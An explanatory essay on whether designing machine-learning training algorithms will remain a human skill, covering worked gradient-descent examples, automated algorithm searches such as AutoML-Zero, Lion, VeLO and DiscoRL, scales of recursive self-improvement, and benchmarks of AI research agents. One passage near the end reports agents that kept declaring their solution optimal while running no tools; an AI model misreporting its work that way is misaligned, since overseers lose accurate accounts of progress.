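# Will designing machine-learning algorithms remain a human skill for the next century?

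## What would it mean for this work to remain a human skill?

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which a program gets its behaviour from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. The program is called a model, and the procedure that uses examples to turn an untrained model into a working one is called a training algorithm. So far, people have designed, tested and chosen these algorithms. Whether this work will still be a human skill in 2126 depends on how the technology develops and on what counts as a skill remaining human, which is not obvious.

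### Training a model

Suppose a courier firm wants to predict how long a delivery takes from its distance. It has records of three trips: 1 km took 4 minutes, 2 km took 8 and 3 km took 12. The model is a single multiplication, predicted time = w × distance, and training has to find w. At the start w is 0, so every prediction is 0 and every prediction is wrong. The training program squares each error and averages the squares. Then it works out the slope of that average (how fast it would change if w rose a little) and moves w a step downhill:

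w ← w − η × (2/3) Σ x(wx − y)

Here x is the distance, y is the recorded time, the sum runs over the three trips, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. At w = 0 the slope is −37.3. With η = 0.05, w goes to 1.87, then 2.86, then 3.39, and after ten steps it reaches 3.99, almost exactly the correct value of 4. With η = 0.25 and everything else unchanged, the steps overshoot, and w goes to 9.33, then −3.11, then 13.48, getting further from 4 each time.

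A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, goes through the same cycle with billions of numbers in place of one, and with the next piece of a text in place of the delivery time. Developers usually follow this with post-training, which adapts the trained model to particular tasks or ways of behaving. At either scale an engineer has to settle the same things:

- The objective is the quantity that training drives down. Squared error gives great weight to the one trip on which the courier stopped for lunch; plain absolute error gives it less.
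- The architecture is the form of the model. A single multiplication has no room for the two minutes a courier spends at the door. Adding a constant makes room.
- The update rule turns errors into changes. The rule above uses only the current slope, while others carry over part of the previous step.
- The data are the examples and the order in which training uses them. A model trained only on Sunday trips will do badly on Monday morning.
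- The settings are numbers such as the learning rate and the count of steps.

Running the update until w settles is the inner loop: it trains one model. When the engineer sees w flying off, lowers the learning rate, trains again and compares the two models on trips that neither run used, that is a turn of the outer loop, which changes the training algorithm and judges it by the models it produces. Han, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, write the distinction as a pair of equations:

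xₜ₊₁ = U(φₜ; xₜ, Dₜ)

φₜ₊₁ = R(φₜ, xₜ, Dₜ)

The model's state after round t is x, and D is the experience available to learn from. The improver, φ, is the procedure that turns experience into a better model. U applies φ, and R revises it. For example, a robot learning to grasp changes x when it adjusts its grip after failed attempts. It changes φ if it also works out that it has too few examples of objects slipping, changes how it collects examples, and keeps that change for later training.

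At the courier firm, R is the engineer, and the question is whether R will still need a person a century from now. Han and colleagues describe systems that write and keep new reward code (the code that scores a robot's attempts), while the program that generates this code does not change. Whoever wrote that program also did design work, at a higher level. Automating the outer loop can therefore move human design up a level without ending it, so anyone who claims that people are no longer involved has to check the level above the automated one.

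### The stages of the work

The outer loop consists of several jobs. The first is choosing a problem. A researcher might think, for example, that language models spend too much computation on long texts. The second is forming an idea, such as letting the model skip most of the comparisons it makes between pairs of words, a technique known as sparse attention. The researcher then writes the code, runs the experiment and diagnoses the result, since a bad score may come from a bad idea or from a bug. Last, the researcher decides whether to pursue the idea, change it or drop it. Choosing the problem and making this final decision draw most on research judgement, the ability to pick which ideas and experiments deserve time and computing power before the results are known.

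Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for an hour each for *Automation of AI R&D*, a report for the research institute Epoch AI. Four had helped to develop large language models at leading companies or in leading open-source projects. The participants described a cycle of hypotheses, experiments and results that repeatedly leads to smaller cycles within it. When a result is unexpected, researchers need a hypothesis about its cause and then an experiment to test it. One participant estimated that a fairly complex training method takes about five rounds of debugging.

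Six of the eight participants stressed that planning and forming hypotheses are very important, but their descriptions suggest that these take little time. All eight called engineering and debugging important and slow. In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), the shorter account of the same interviews, one participant recalls spending at least a month on variants of sparse attention. If a machine could do well-defined jobs of that kind, the participant said, "60% of my time would be automated". Another put the time saved at "hours or days in a multi-month project". The two accounts differ slightly on senior staff. In the shorter one, engineering stays central to everyone's work, while in the full report, the more senior participants spend less time on it as they move into management.

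The interviews are weak evidence for any exact split of hours, because eight people described their own work from memory and nobody logged their time. They also date from August 2024, when the tools under discussion were coding assistants such as Copilot, so they serve better as a baseline than as an account of present practice. The pattern is still believable, and it means machines could take over most of the hours and leave people with the small part that the participants thought decided whether a project was worth doing. Whether the work would then count as nearly automated or still human depends on whether one measures hours or asks who steers it.

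All eight expected automation over the following five years to centre on implementation, while people continued to form hypotheses and analyse results. They disagreed about how far it would go. Two expected agents that could code and run whole experiments from a plain description, four expected better assistants but little full automation, and two expected only modest help. The obstacles they listed were reliability, open-ended planning, reasoning over long contexts, deep reasoning and novelty. Poor reliability causes problems well beyond coding. If an agent reports that an architecture failed, the researcher still has to find out whether the architecture is poor or the agent made a mistake, and if that takes long enough, the agent hasn't saved any time.

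One participant doubted that the stages can be separated, arguing that writing the code for something new forces a researcher to notice every decision it involves, and that this knowledge makes later diagnosis possible. If so, handing over implementation would weaken the judgement that people were meant to keep. But the interviews also contain evidence that the stages can be at least partly separated, because some students already carry out project ideas that came from their advisers. Those advisers presumably once wrote plenty of code themselves, though, so the practice doesn't show that people who have never written code can develop that judgement.

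### Three readings of the claim

"Designing training algorithms will remain a human skill" can mean at least three things.

Designing machine-learning algorithms could remain a human skill in the sense that only people can do it. People might use machines for parts of the work, but no machine could produce a usable new training algorithm without them.

Under the weaker, better-with-people reading, this work remains a human skill if adding people still gives a better result for the same money, or the same result for less, even if machines can do all of it alone.

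On the living-skill reading, designing training algorithms remains a human skill as long as some people still know how to do it, whether or not anyone needs them to. Chess is still a human skill in this sense.

If only people can do this work, the other two readings also hold for as long as the work continues. But those two can hold when the first doesn't, as an invented case shows. In 2126 a hospital group wants a model that warns of dangerous heart rhythms using data from a new type of implant. Its design system, working alone, produces a training algorithm, and the resulting model misses 20 dangerous episodes in every 1,000. When an engineer reads the system's proposals and rejects some of them, the resulting model misses 17. No amount of extra computing time gets the system below 20 on its own. In the same city, thirty people attend an evening class where they write update rules by hand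 for pleasure.

The only-people reading is false here, since the system managed without anyone. The better-with-people reading is true, because the engineer's help saves lives that no further spending on the machine would save. The living-skill reading is also true, because the engineer and the evening class both keep the skill alive. If next year's system misses 17 by itself and the engineer adds nothing, the better-with-people reading becomes false, but the living-skill reading stays true because the evening class continues. Alternatively, the class might close and the engineer retire, leaving a successor who can spot weak proposals but, like everybody else, couldn't build a training algorithm from nothing. People would still improve the result, but the skill in its full sense would be gone. Economists call part of this deskilling. Owen, reviewing their work, separates full automation of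 a task from partial automation, which makes workers more productive, and from deskilling, which lowers the skill that a task requires.

The doctors in this story do not count as designers, because they only tell the system which episodes matter. The objective has to reflect that, but somebody or something must still turn their request into a quantity that training can minimize.

Each reading would be disproved by a different observation. The only-people reading would be false if a system turned a stated need into a finished training algorithm, with nobody choosing, repairing or filtering along the way, and the result matched what competent engineers produce on a fair range of new problems. Failed attempts can't prove this reading true, because the next system might succeed.

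On one reading, algorithm design remains a human skill if it goes better with people than without them. Researchers could test this by comparing two design efforts, one with people and one without, on the same problems and with the same total budget, including wages. If the effort with people does no better on any important class of problem, the reading is false for that year. It could become true again if computing became more expensive or a new kind of problem appeared, so the claim holds for the whole century only if people keep improving the results throughout it.

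The living-skill reading is the hardest to refute, because it holds as long as one person can do the work. To refute it, an observer would have to give data, an untrained model and an ordinary computer, but no design system, to the people most likely to succeed, and watch all of them fail. Textbooks alone would not make the reading true. Owen reports one participant's remark that much of the job, such as dealing with faults in large computing clusters, never appears in research papers, so anyone who relearned the skill only from written records would miss parts of it.

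### A scale of partial automation

Between a person doing everything and a machine doing everything lie many arrangements. Duan and colleagues proposed a way to order them in *The Last AI Built by Humans*, a preprint that, according to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, went online on 10 September 2026 and had not passed peer review. Its subject is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the making of their successors, which then do so better in turn. The team came from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and other institutions, as CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* reports. An improvement counts only if it lasts beyond a single task and passes to successor systems. The five levels run roughly as follows, with the courier firm added as illustration:

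1. The system carries out an improvement procedure that engineers designed. It tries the ten learning rates on the engineer's list and keeps the best.
2. The system chooses how to improve. It decides to leave the learning rate alone and add a constant to the model.
3. The system works out what experience it lacks. It asks for trips from the rush hour.
4. The system goes on adapting after deployment. A bridge closes, and it retrains without waiting for an instruction.
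5. The system lastingly improves the methods of improvement themselves. It rewrites the way it proposes and judges changes, and later rounds use the new way.

The fourth rung is the least certain in this list because CNA mentions adaptation after deployment among the later stages without giving it a number. The team gave no timetable for any of the stages, but expected software engineering to move through them sooner than robotics or scientific discovery.

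A system at a middle level can still leave much of the work to people. In *Compile Once, Run Cheap*, Bai, Bai and colleagues (2026) had a language model write control programs for a simulated two-armed robot, run them, read a record of the failures and revise the programs. They place this loop at the first three levels and make no claim to the fifth, because the model's weights, prompts, tools and method of diagnosing faults stayed fixed throughout. The researchers also set the pass mark at 95% success with no safety stops, which the system never reached on three of the seven tasks. People made everything that Han and colleagues would call the improver.

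Designing training algorithms belongs at the top level. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), which sets out a separate scale for robotics, counts any retained change to the objective, update rule, training configuration, curriculum or selection criterion as a meta-level update. The courier firm's engineer had to decide on nearly the same things.

The only-people reading holds at level 1. Through levels 2 to 4, it fails for one stage of the work after another, wherever the machine's choices are good enough to use. At level 5 it fails completely if the system really can work without people. It could also fail sooner, because a machine could do the whole job of designing excellent training algorithms for other models without getting any better at it. The living-skill reading has no place on the scale, since the levels describe machines and don't cover what people can still do.

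The better-with-people reading doesn't correspond to any one level either, because the levels record who does the work and little about how well it is done. A level 5 system could rewrite its own methods and still do worse than a good engineer. Evidence on quality at that level is scarce. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reviews 114 studies of self-improving systems, 26 of which claimed a better improvement procedure. Only 4 of those 26 ran the earlier and later procedures from identical starting points on equal budgets, which is how to tell a better procedure from a better starting point. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey by Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), concludes that systems have improved how they produce later updates in limited settings, but that nobody has yet established unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement. Even a well-controlled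 comparison of this kind only measures a machine against its own earlier version, so testing the better-with-people reading would require an arm that includes a person.

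## How does a program search for a better training algorithm?

Well before language models could write usable code, researchers wrote programs that automated parts of the outer loop, the engineer's cycle of changing an algorithm, training with it and comparing the results. Such a program needs an exact statement of what it may change and what counts as better, but it doesn't need to understand the changes it proposes.

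### The two-level problem

The inner and outer loops fit into two lines:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − U(gₜ; θ), for t = 0, 1, …, N − 1

θ* = argmin over θ in Θ of (1/K) Σₖ Lₖ(w_N(θ, k))

The upper line is the inner loop. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are together called w, t counts the training steps, and N is the total number of steps. The gradient g is the slope of the training error with respect to each weight, and U is the update rule. θ contains everything about the training algorithm that the search may change. If that includes the architecture or the order of the data, θ affects g as well as U.

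The lower line is the outer loop. Θ is the search space, the set of candidate algorithms the search can express and try. There are K tasks, k stands for any one of them, and w_N(θ, k) are the weights of a model after algorithm θ has trained it on task k for N steps. Lₖ is the validation loss, the model's error on examples from task k that weren't used in training. "Argmin" means the θ with the lowest average loss, which is labeled θ*.

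At the courier firm, θ is just the learning rate η, and U(g; η) = ηg. Suppose the engineer allows three values, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25, trains for ten steps with each, and tests the results on a fourth trip, which covered 5 km in 20 minutes. The runs end with w at 3.99, 4.00 and −67.0, giving predictions of 19.96 minutes, 20.00 minutes and −335 minutes. The search returns 0.1. Choosing this one number required three complete training runs, which is quick here but slow when a single run lasts for days.

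How the outer loop can improve θ depends on what θ is. If θ is a list of numbers, small changes to it usually cause small changes in the loss, so the search can follow the slope of the loss downhill, much as training does. If θ is the text of a program, there is no slope to follow, because an operation such as adding can't be changed gradually into multiplying. The search then has to change the text and measure the resulting loss.

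### Settings and architectures

The smallest search spaces contain only settings. *VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) tuned existing hand-written update rules to serve as strong rivals for its own optimiser, trying 15 learning rates for each, every one about three times the one before. For a more flexible relative of Adam, a widely used update rule, it tried 1,000 combinations of settings. Each model trained in less than an hour on one chip, so this larger search took up to 1,000 chip-hours per task. Trying only ten combinations from a list learned in an earlier search worked much better than tuning the learning rate alone, which suggests that results from earlier tasks can replace much of the search on new ones.

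Architecture search extends the idea to the model's structure. A program assembles layers into a network, trains it, and measures its accuracy on held-out examples. Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) point out in *AutoML-Zero* that these layers were typically sophisticated parts designed by experts. Within two years, improvements to the search space reduced the number of graphics processors needed for comparable experiments from hundreds to one.

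Careful design of the space also made it hard to tell how much the search contributed. Real and colleagues cite Li and Talwalkar (2019), among others, for the finding that advanced search methods often do only slightly better than random sampling from the same space. If one design in 20 is good, 60 random draws have a 95% chance of including at least one, but if one in a trillion is good, the same chance takes about three trillion draws. Random search is therefore hard to beat when people have already filled the space with good designs, so a fair test of a search method needs a space where good designs are rare.

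### Evolving whole programs

Such spaces are usually far too large to test every program. Suppose a training algorithm is a program with 20 positions and 10 options for each. That makes 10²⁰ possible programs, and at 20 minutes per test, one chip would need about 4 × 10¹⁵ years to test them all.

The search program tests candidate algorithms on a proxy task, a small stand-in for the training that researchers care about. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) used proxies that took up to 20 minutes on one TPU, Google's chip for machine learning. Their target tasks could be more than 10,000 times larger and take days on 512 newer chips.

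Pruning then reduces the number of tests. Before running a program, Chen and colleagues checked whether it was valid and whether it did the same calculation as an earlier program written differently. Near the end of their searches, about 89% of proposed programs matched one they had already scored, so skipping the repeats cut the computation roughly tenfold.

Mutation means changing a good program slightly instead of writing a new one at random. In the invented example, every program has 180 neighbours that differ from it in one position. If each correct choice improves the score by itself, the search can test all 180, keep the best and repeat, reaching the best possible program within 20 rounds, or 3,600 tests. If nine in ten of those tests duplicate earlier ones, 360 remain, and one chip finishes them in five days. But if the score improved only when all 20 choices were right together,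 mutation would be no better than guessing.

AutoML-Zero tested how far such a search could go with very little human guidance. Real and colleagues divided each program into three parts: Setup prepares the memory, Predict produces an answer, and Learn uses the correct answer to change the memory. Programs could use 65 operations of roughly high-school level, which included no derivatives or machine-learning concepts. Every program started empty. The search repeatedly picked a few programs at random, copied the best, changed the copy (by adding, removing or altering an instruction, for example) and discarded the oldest program in the population. Each program's score was its accuracy on held-out examples, mostly in telling two kinds of object apart in tiny photographs. These tasks were small enough for one processor core to test 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second, and the main experiments used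 10,000 processes.

Good programs were too rare for random search to match evolution. Even for fitting a straight-line relationship, only about one program in ten million beat a hand-written reference, and evolution was five times as efficient as random sampling. The gap widened on harder tasks. When a small neural network generated the data, random search found nothing, while evolution produced a neural network together with backpropagation, the standard method for working out how each weight should change. Evolution did this only when the search used many tasks. With a single task, the winning program contained the right weights as constants, so no learning was needed.

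The search started from empty programs and used real photographs. The best evolved algorithm reached 84.06% accuracy, against 82.22% for a two-layer network given the same total computing budget for tuning. This was a striking result for a search that started with empty programs, but the two-layer network was a modest baseline. The search space couldn't express convolution, a basic ingredient of the image models of the time.

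Chen and colleagues turned the method towards practical training. They started from AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, which shrinks each weight a little at every step, and allowed 45 common mathematical functions. They estimated the number of possible programs as

n_f^l × n_v^(n_a × l)

where n_f is the number of functions, n_v the number of variables, n_a the average number of inputs per statement and l the number of statements. With eight statements, five variables and two inputs each, that is already about 10²⁴. The best of more than two million random programs was still much worse than AdamW. Each evolutionary search ran for about 72 hours on 100 TPUs, and all the searches together cost about 3,000 TPU-days.

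The raw winner was an odd piece of mathematics. It put gradients through an arcsine, calculated a hyperbolic cosine that the next step overwrote, and divided a number by the square root of its own square, which leaves only the number's sign. Chen and colleagues removed the parts that made no difference, rewrote the rest by hand and called the result Lion:

| | AdamW | Lion |
|---|---|---|
| Combine past and present | m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g | u ← sign(β₁m + (1 − β₁)g) |
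| Update the other record | v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g² | m ← β₂m + (1 − β₂)g |
| Change the weight | w ← w − η(m/√v + λw) | w ← w − η(u + λw) |
| Default constants | β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 | β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.99 |

Here m is a running average of the gradient, v is a running average of its square, and λ sets the weight decay. (The table leaves out two small corrections in AdamW.) Suppose the gradients for one weight have swung between about −1 and 1, so that v is near 1, while m is 0.1 and the current gradient is 0.5. Both rules combine m and the current gradient into 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.14. Ignoring weight decay, AdamW divides this by roughly 1 and moves the weight by 0.14η. Lion keeps only the plus sign and moves the weight by the full η, which is why it needs a smaller learning rate. Lion also stores only m, while AdamW stores both m and v. For one image model, this cut the number of chips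 needed from 16 to 8.

Lion raised the accuracy of some image models by up to 2 percentage points and cut the computation needed for one kind of pre-training to as little as a fifth. Google also used it in the production system that predicts clicks on search advertisements. In language modelling, Lion was up to twice as fast on one smaller dataset, but on a large internal dataset its models predicted text no better than those trained with Adafactor, a memory-saving relative of Adam. Lion's models scored somewhat higher on language tasks afterwards, but Chen and colleagues considered prediction the more reliable measure.

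### Training the update rule itself

Metz and colleagues replaced the written formula with a learned optimiser, an update rule that is itself trained. Their optimiser, VeLO, is a neural network, and θ is the set of its weights. Each update must take little compute, because VeLO runs at every training step of every model it trains. It therefore uses a larger network only once per step for each block of the model's weights. This network takes in statistics about the block, the current loss and the fraction of training completed, and generates the settings for a tiny network with four hidden units per layer. The tiny network then calculates the update for each weight in the block.

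To train VeLO, the outer loop made small random changes to θ, trained models from start to finish with the changed versions, and moved θ in the direction that gave lower losses. It measured the loss on the training examples at the end of each run, whereas the formula above uses held-out examples. The tasks included image, text and other models, some deliberately altered, for example by lowering numerical precision. The training took about 4,000 TPU-months, some 40 times as many chip-days as the search for Lion, although the two projects may have used different generations of chip.

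Metz and colleagues tested VeLO on 83 relatively small tasks without tuning it for any of them. It beat every rule whose learning rate they had tuned. On more than 85% of the tasks it also beat the best of the 1,000 combinations for the flexible relative of Adam. On about half the tasks it was more than four times as fast as Adam with a tuned learning rate. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023), an evaluation of VeLO, notes that the user still has to state the total number of training steps at the outset. That makes it awkward to continue training a finished model, and in Metz and colleagues' tests, restarting VeLO from scratch on a partly trained model often made the loss jump.

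### Learned rules for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, through the rewards its actions bring. Nobody supplies the correct action, so the training rule has to do more than adjust weights in response to known errors. Human designers have usually solved this by making the agent predict particular quantities, such as the total future reward an action will bring. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) described it as an open question whether automated discovery could replace such basic concepts. The paper's method learned an update rule in simple environments, including grid worlds, and the rule also worked on Atari video games.

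Its successor, DiscoRL, uses much richer environments. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, the project page for their article in *Nature*, describe a process that goes roughly as follows:

1. Many agents interact with their own environments. Each produces probabilities for its possible actions and a set of extra predictions with no meaning assigned in advance.
2. A shared neural network, the meta-network, takes in the agents' actions, rewards and predictions. It outputs targets for both the action probabilities and the predictions.
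3. The agents' weights change so that their outputs move towards these targets. This is the inner loop.
4. The outer loop measures how well the updated agents perform, calculates how the meta-network affected that performance, and adjusts the meta-network accordingly.
5. After many rounds, the researchers freeze the meta-network and use it to train new agents from scratch.

The search space is therefore every setting of the meta-network's weights, and the feedback is reward instead of validation loss. DiscoRL can calculate a gradient for those weights by working backwards through the agents' updates, which is impossible when the candidates are program text. The extra predictions turned out to track quantities such as upcoming large rewards and how undecided the agent would be about its next actions.

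Oh and colleagues produced the rule Disco57 from 57 Atari games and Disco103 from a wider set of environments. They report that DiscoRL beat or matched the best existing methods on several demanding benchmarks. Performance improved with more varied training environments, and the rules also worked in unfamiliar ones. Gaspard (2026) reports in *GREMLIN* that discovering Disco103 took 2,048 TPU cores for 60 hours, and that Disco57 took about 34 billion steps of play to reach its best reported form.

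Gaspard also ran a small independent test of Disco103 against DQN, a well-known hand-designed method, using simple agents trained for 4 million steps each. DQN scored higher on four of six games. Disco103 did better on Seaquest and scored about twice as high on Qbert, though its five Qbert agents differed widely. The test is weak evidence against the original results, because DiscoRL's own agents were larger, learned from images and trained for at least 20 million steps. It does suggest that a rule that excels under some conditions may not be the best choice under others.

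Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, found the same unevenness in tiny controlled environments. In a game of continuously catching a bouncing ball, Disco103 scored 0.94 on a normalised scale and DQN scored 0.77. In a tracking task, DQN scored 0.96 and Disco103 scored 0.73. Luo also examined the internal memory that Disco103 carries from one update to the next. With this memory, the rule could still train agents well in one catching game when all rewards were a thousand times smaller or larger than usual. When Luo kept resetting the memory to zero, the rule still worked with the larger rewards but not with the smaller ones. Nobody had written that ability into the rule, so reading a formula could not have revealed it.

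### Short runs and small models

A search that tests training algorithms only on short runs can choose one that does worse on long runs. Suppose algorithm A halves the remaining error at each step but never gets it below 5% of its starting value, while algorithm B removes a tenth of the remaining error at each step and has no such floor. After ten steps, A has 5% of the error left and B has 35%. After fifty steps, A still has 5% and B has about 0.5%. A search that stops every run after ten steps will choose A, even if its users plan to train for much longer.

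Real and colleagues found that their searches adapted to the length of training they were given. With only 10 passes through the data, all 30 searches evolved a learning rate that shrinks over time, a common trick for finishing quickly. With 100 passes, 3 out of 30 did.

Metz and colleagues tried to avoid the problem in VeLO by training every model to completion and scoring only the final loss. They gradually moved to longer runs, first of up to 20,000 steps and then of up to 200,000. This extended the length of run that VeLO could handle, but only up to a point. On a task that involved predicting the energies of crystals, VeLO was far better than a tuned rival for runs of up to about 150,000 steps, but at 200,000 or more it fell behind and did worse than it had in shorter runs. DiscoRL used even longer runs, giving agents lifetimes of 20 to 200 million steps during discovery. Short tests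 can also make a slow but sound rule look useless. In one of Gaspard's games, agents using a newly learned rule almost never succeeded after 500,000 steps, but four out of five had learned to reach the goal by 4 million.

Training on small models causes a similar problem. VeLO did worse relative to ordinary rules on models above about 500 million weights, a size its training tasks hardly approached. On a language model with 8 billion weights, it was unstable and did worse than an untuned rival.

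Chen and colleagues dealt with this by adding a filter after the search. Programs that did well on the proxy had to beat the baseline on a task ten times larger before they could go on to one a hundred times larger. They needed the filter because many searches kept improving on the proxy after their programs had started to get worse on bigger tasks. This began about 15% of the way through one search and about 90% of the way through another, and searches in which it began later tended to produce rules that generalised better. Lion passed the filter and worked on much larger models, but it had no advantage on the large internal text dataset, so passing doesn't guarantee a gain everywhere. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a review of optimisers for language models, still calls for especially careful checks of discovered rules across model sizes and kinds of training. Hand-written algorithms need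 the same checks because they can also lose their advantage at a different scale.

### Choosing a fair rival

The random-search criticism is one case of a wider problem: a discovered algorithm can look good because it was compared with a weak rival. Chen and colleagues responded by giving both random search and a search that only tuned AdamW's constants four times as much computing power as their evolutionary search. The evolutionary search still did clearly better, which shows that the method added something, at least on the proxy task.

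Methods being compared can also differ in ways unrelated to the rule. After agents had learned to play a simple game, Luo reversed the controls, and Disco103 seemed to recover much better than DQN. But DQN was storing a different amount of past experience, much of it from before the reversal. When Luo gave both methods the same storage, DQN did slightly better. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, noted a severe lack of comparisons between the different ways of discovering such rules, so it is less certain that any one of them is superior than individual success stories suggest.

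### Who designs the search space?

Each search described here could find only the algorithms that its designers' choices allowed. AutoML-Zero processed one example at a time, which ruled out techniques that need a whole batch. Earlier searches for optimisers could not change how the running average of gradients is kept. Chen and colleagues allowed this change, which mattered because versions of Lion that used one constant instead of two did worse than AdamW. But their search space lacked the functions needed for some more advanced optimisers. VeLO and DiscoRL use neural networks instead of written formulas, but people still chose the form of the networks, their inputs and the tasks that provide feedback.

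*OPTScientist* (2026) explains that searches over unrestricted code often produce invalid or fragile programs that are hard to check, while narrow search spaces mostly yield variations on known ideas. Its system, one of the newer ones that use several AI agents, works inside a special programming language for optimisers, which somebody had to design. The language fixes which kinds of quantity a program can store and combine, but still allows several quite different mechanisms.

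People therefore did essential work in all four kinds of search, so none of them disproves the only-people reading. But the searches did automate a real part of the job, since no person proposed Lion's update rule or chose the meaning of DiscoRL's predictions. People still defined the search space, chose the tasks, set the score and, in Lion's case, cleaned up the winning algorithm.

Gaspard tried to automate one of those remaining jobs, the design of training environments. Gaspard's GREMLIN uses DiscoRL's discovery method but replaces human-designed games with 16 games whose dynamics and rewards come from random neural networks. The resulting rule trained agents better than the untrained meta-network did on all 26 evaluation games, including six designed by people. It still did worse than DQN on all six human-designed games, after a discovery run of about 616 GPU-hours, a tiny fraction of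 DiscoRL's. Gaspard still chose the form of the random games and kept only those on which a variant of DQN could learn to beat simple fixed strategies.

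## How well do AI agents improve training methods in public tests?

The searches that found Lion and DiscoRL could change only what their designers had put into the search space. A research agent is a language model with tools that proposes changes, writes code, runs experiments and acts on the results, so it can try any training program it can write. In public tests, people still choose the goal and how to score it, and much of what agents achieve depends on those choices.

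### One program or many

The plainest example is autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2026. The agent gets a single file that trains a small language model, and it may change anything in the file, including the architecture and the update rule. Each round has four steps:

1. The agent looks at the file and at earlier results, and proposes a change.
2. It edits the file and trains a new model from scratch for five minutes.
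3. A fixed program scores the model on text kept out of training. The score, bits per byte, is the average number of bits it takes to store each byte of that text with the help of the model's predictions. Lower is better.
4. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the change and builds on it. Otherwise it goes back to the previous file.

The fixed time makes the rounds comparable, but it also affects which ideas the agent keeps. Suppose a wider network learns 10% more from each step, but each step takes 25% longer. In five minutes it completes 80% as many steps and learns 12% less overall, so the agent drops it, even though it would suit someone who was short of data rather than time.

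Karpathy chose the goal, the starting file, the data and the score, and left the changes to the agent. Most of the changes such a loop finds are small adjustments to settings. *Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that Karpathy's search also found two changes to the architecture.

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, keeps a population of programs instead of one. *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) groups it with systems that put a language model inside an evolutionary search. AlphaEvolve therefore works much as AutoML-Zero did, with a language model in place of random mutation. Each candidate comes from one or a few calls to the model, whereas a research agent can read code, run tests and revise its idea many times before submitting anything.

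Keeping a population of candidates helps when two changes work only together. Suppose a new update rule makes the model worse unless the learning rate is also halved. Karpathy's loop would try the rule, get a worse score and discard it. A population-based search can keep the rule as a lower-scoring candidate until a later change halves the rate. However, experiments on weak candidates leave fewer for the best one.

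### Settings or structure

Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, compared the autoresearch agent with older methods for tuning settings. One of these, TPE, sorts past trials into good and bad and proposes settings that are more common among the good ones. Another, CMA-ES, draws settings at random from a region and keeps moving the region towards better results. Both beat the agent. The agent was free to redesign the algorithm, but its edits behaved like a search over settings, as Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) put it in *AI4AI-Bench*.

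*Auto-Research Arena* gave the opposite ranking. Chen, Ge and colleagues kept Karpathy's small language model and its data but replaced the single score with nine targets. For each target, the agent had to reduce one cost while respecting limits on quality and on other costs:

minimise Target(p), subject to BPB(p) < 1.05 and Resources(p) ≤ b

Here p is the training program, BPB is bits per byte, and b stands for the limits on the other costs. Each search could run up to 100 experiments of ten minutes on one chip. The agents used either Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and TPE searched a fixed list of settings for comparison. These are the best results for six of the nine targets:

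| Target | Starting program | TPE | Best with Opus 5 | Best with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in the model (millions) | 50.33 | 26.35 | 13.20 | 15.28 |
| Text needed in training (millions of tokens) | 398.98 | 387.71 | 152.46 | 159.91 |
| Time to reach the quality limit (seconds) | 600 | 510 | 210 | 240 |
| Calculations per token in training (millions) | 239.08 | 100.27 | 52.15 | 67.25 |
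| Peak memory in training (GiB) | 43.96 | 5.95 | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| Delay when generating text (milliseconds) | 465.28 | 230.74 | 49.70 | 62.74 |

TPE came last overall. The two studies are compatible, because TPE can only adjust numbers that somebody has listed. It does well when the best answer is a combination of those numbers, and it has no way of reaching an answer that needs a new structure. One of the agents' ideas for shrinking the model was of that second kind. The starting program passes text through eight separate blocks, each with its own weights. An agent stored one block and ran it eight times:

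u = h + α × Attention(h)

h = u + β × MLP(u)

In these equations, h is the model's internal record of the text, Attention draws in information from earlier words, and MLP processes each position separately. Only α and β differ between the eight passes, and the model learns them during training. Chen, Ge and colleagues point out that this closely resembles recent human research on looped models. The resemblance suggests the idea is sound, but it makes originality hard to judge, since a language model may have learned the idea's components from published papers.

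The comparison also provided a limited test of whether keeping a population of programs helps. Each agent worked inside a harness, the program that controls what the model sees and what happens to its proposals. The simplest harness kept one program and tried one change at a time, much like Karpathy's loop, and it ranked second with both models. A version that kept up to four programs ranked fifth with Opus 5 and fourth with Astra. GEAR, which evolves a population, ranked fourth with Opus 5 and first with Astra. A hundred experiments is very few for an evolutionary search, so these results provide little evidence of what populations could do with many more experiments.

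Opus 5 produced the best result on all nine targets even though Astra is the newer model. Some harnesses stopped early with Astra, one of them after an average of 15 experiments, which may explain part of the gap.

Zhang and colleagues found that the ranking of agent systems can change completely with the budget. Their tasks involved software and low-level code for chips, where agents follow the same loop but don't produce a training method. On four software tasks, their own system trailed the best rival after a quarter of the budget but led on all four at the end. More budget doesn't always help, however. One run of a rival system stopped improving after 231 million of its one billion tokens. The agents kept declaring their solution optimal, and they ran no tools in 98% of the final 1,500 sessions.

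### When the training run gets longer

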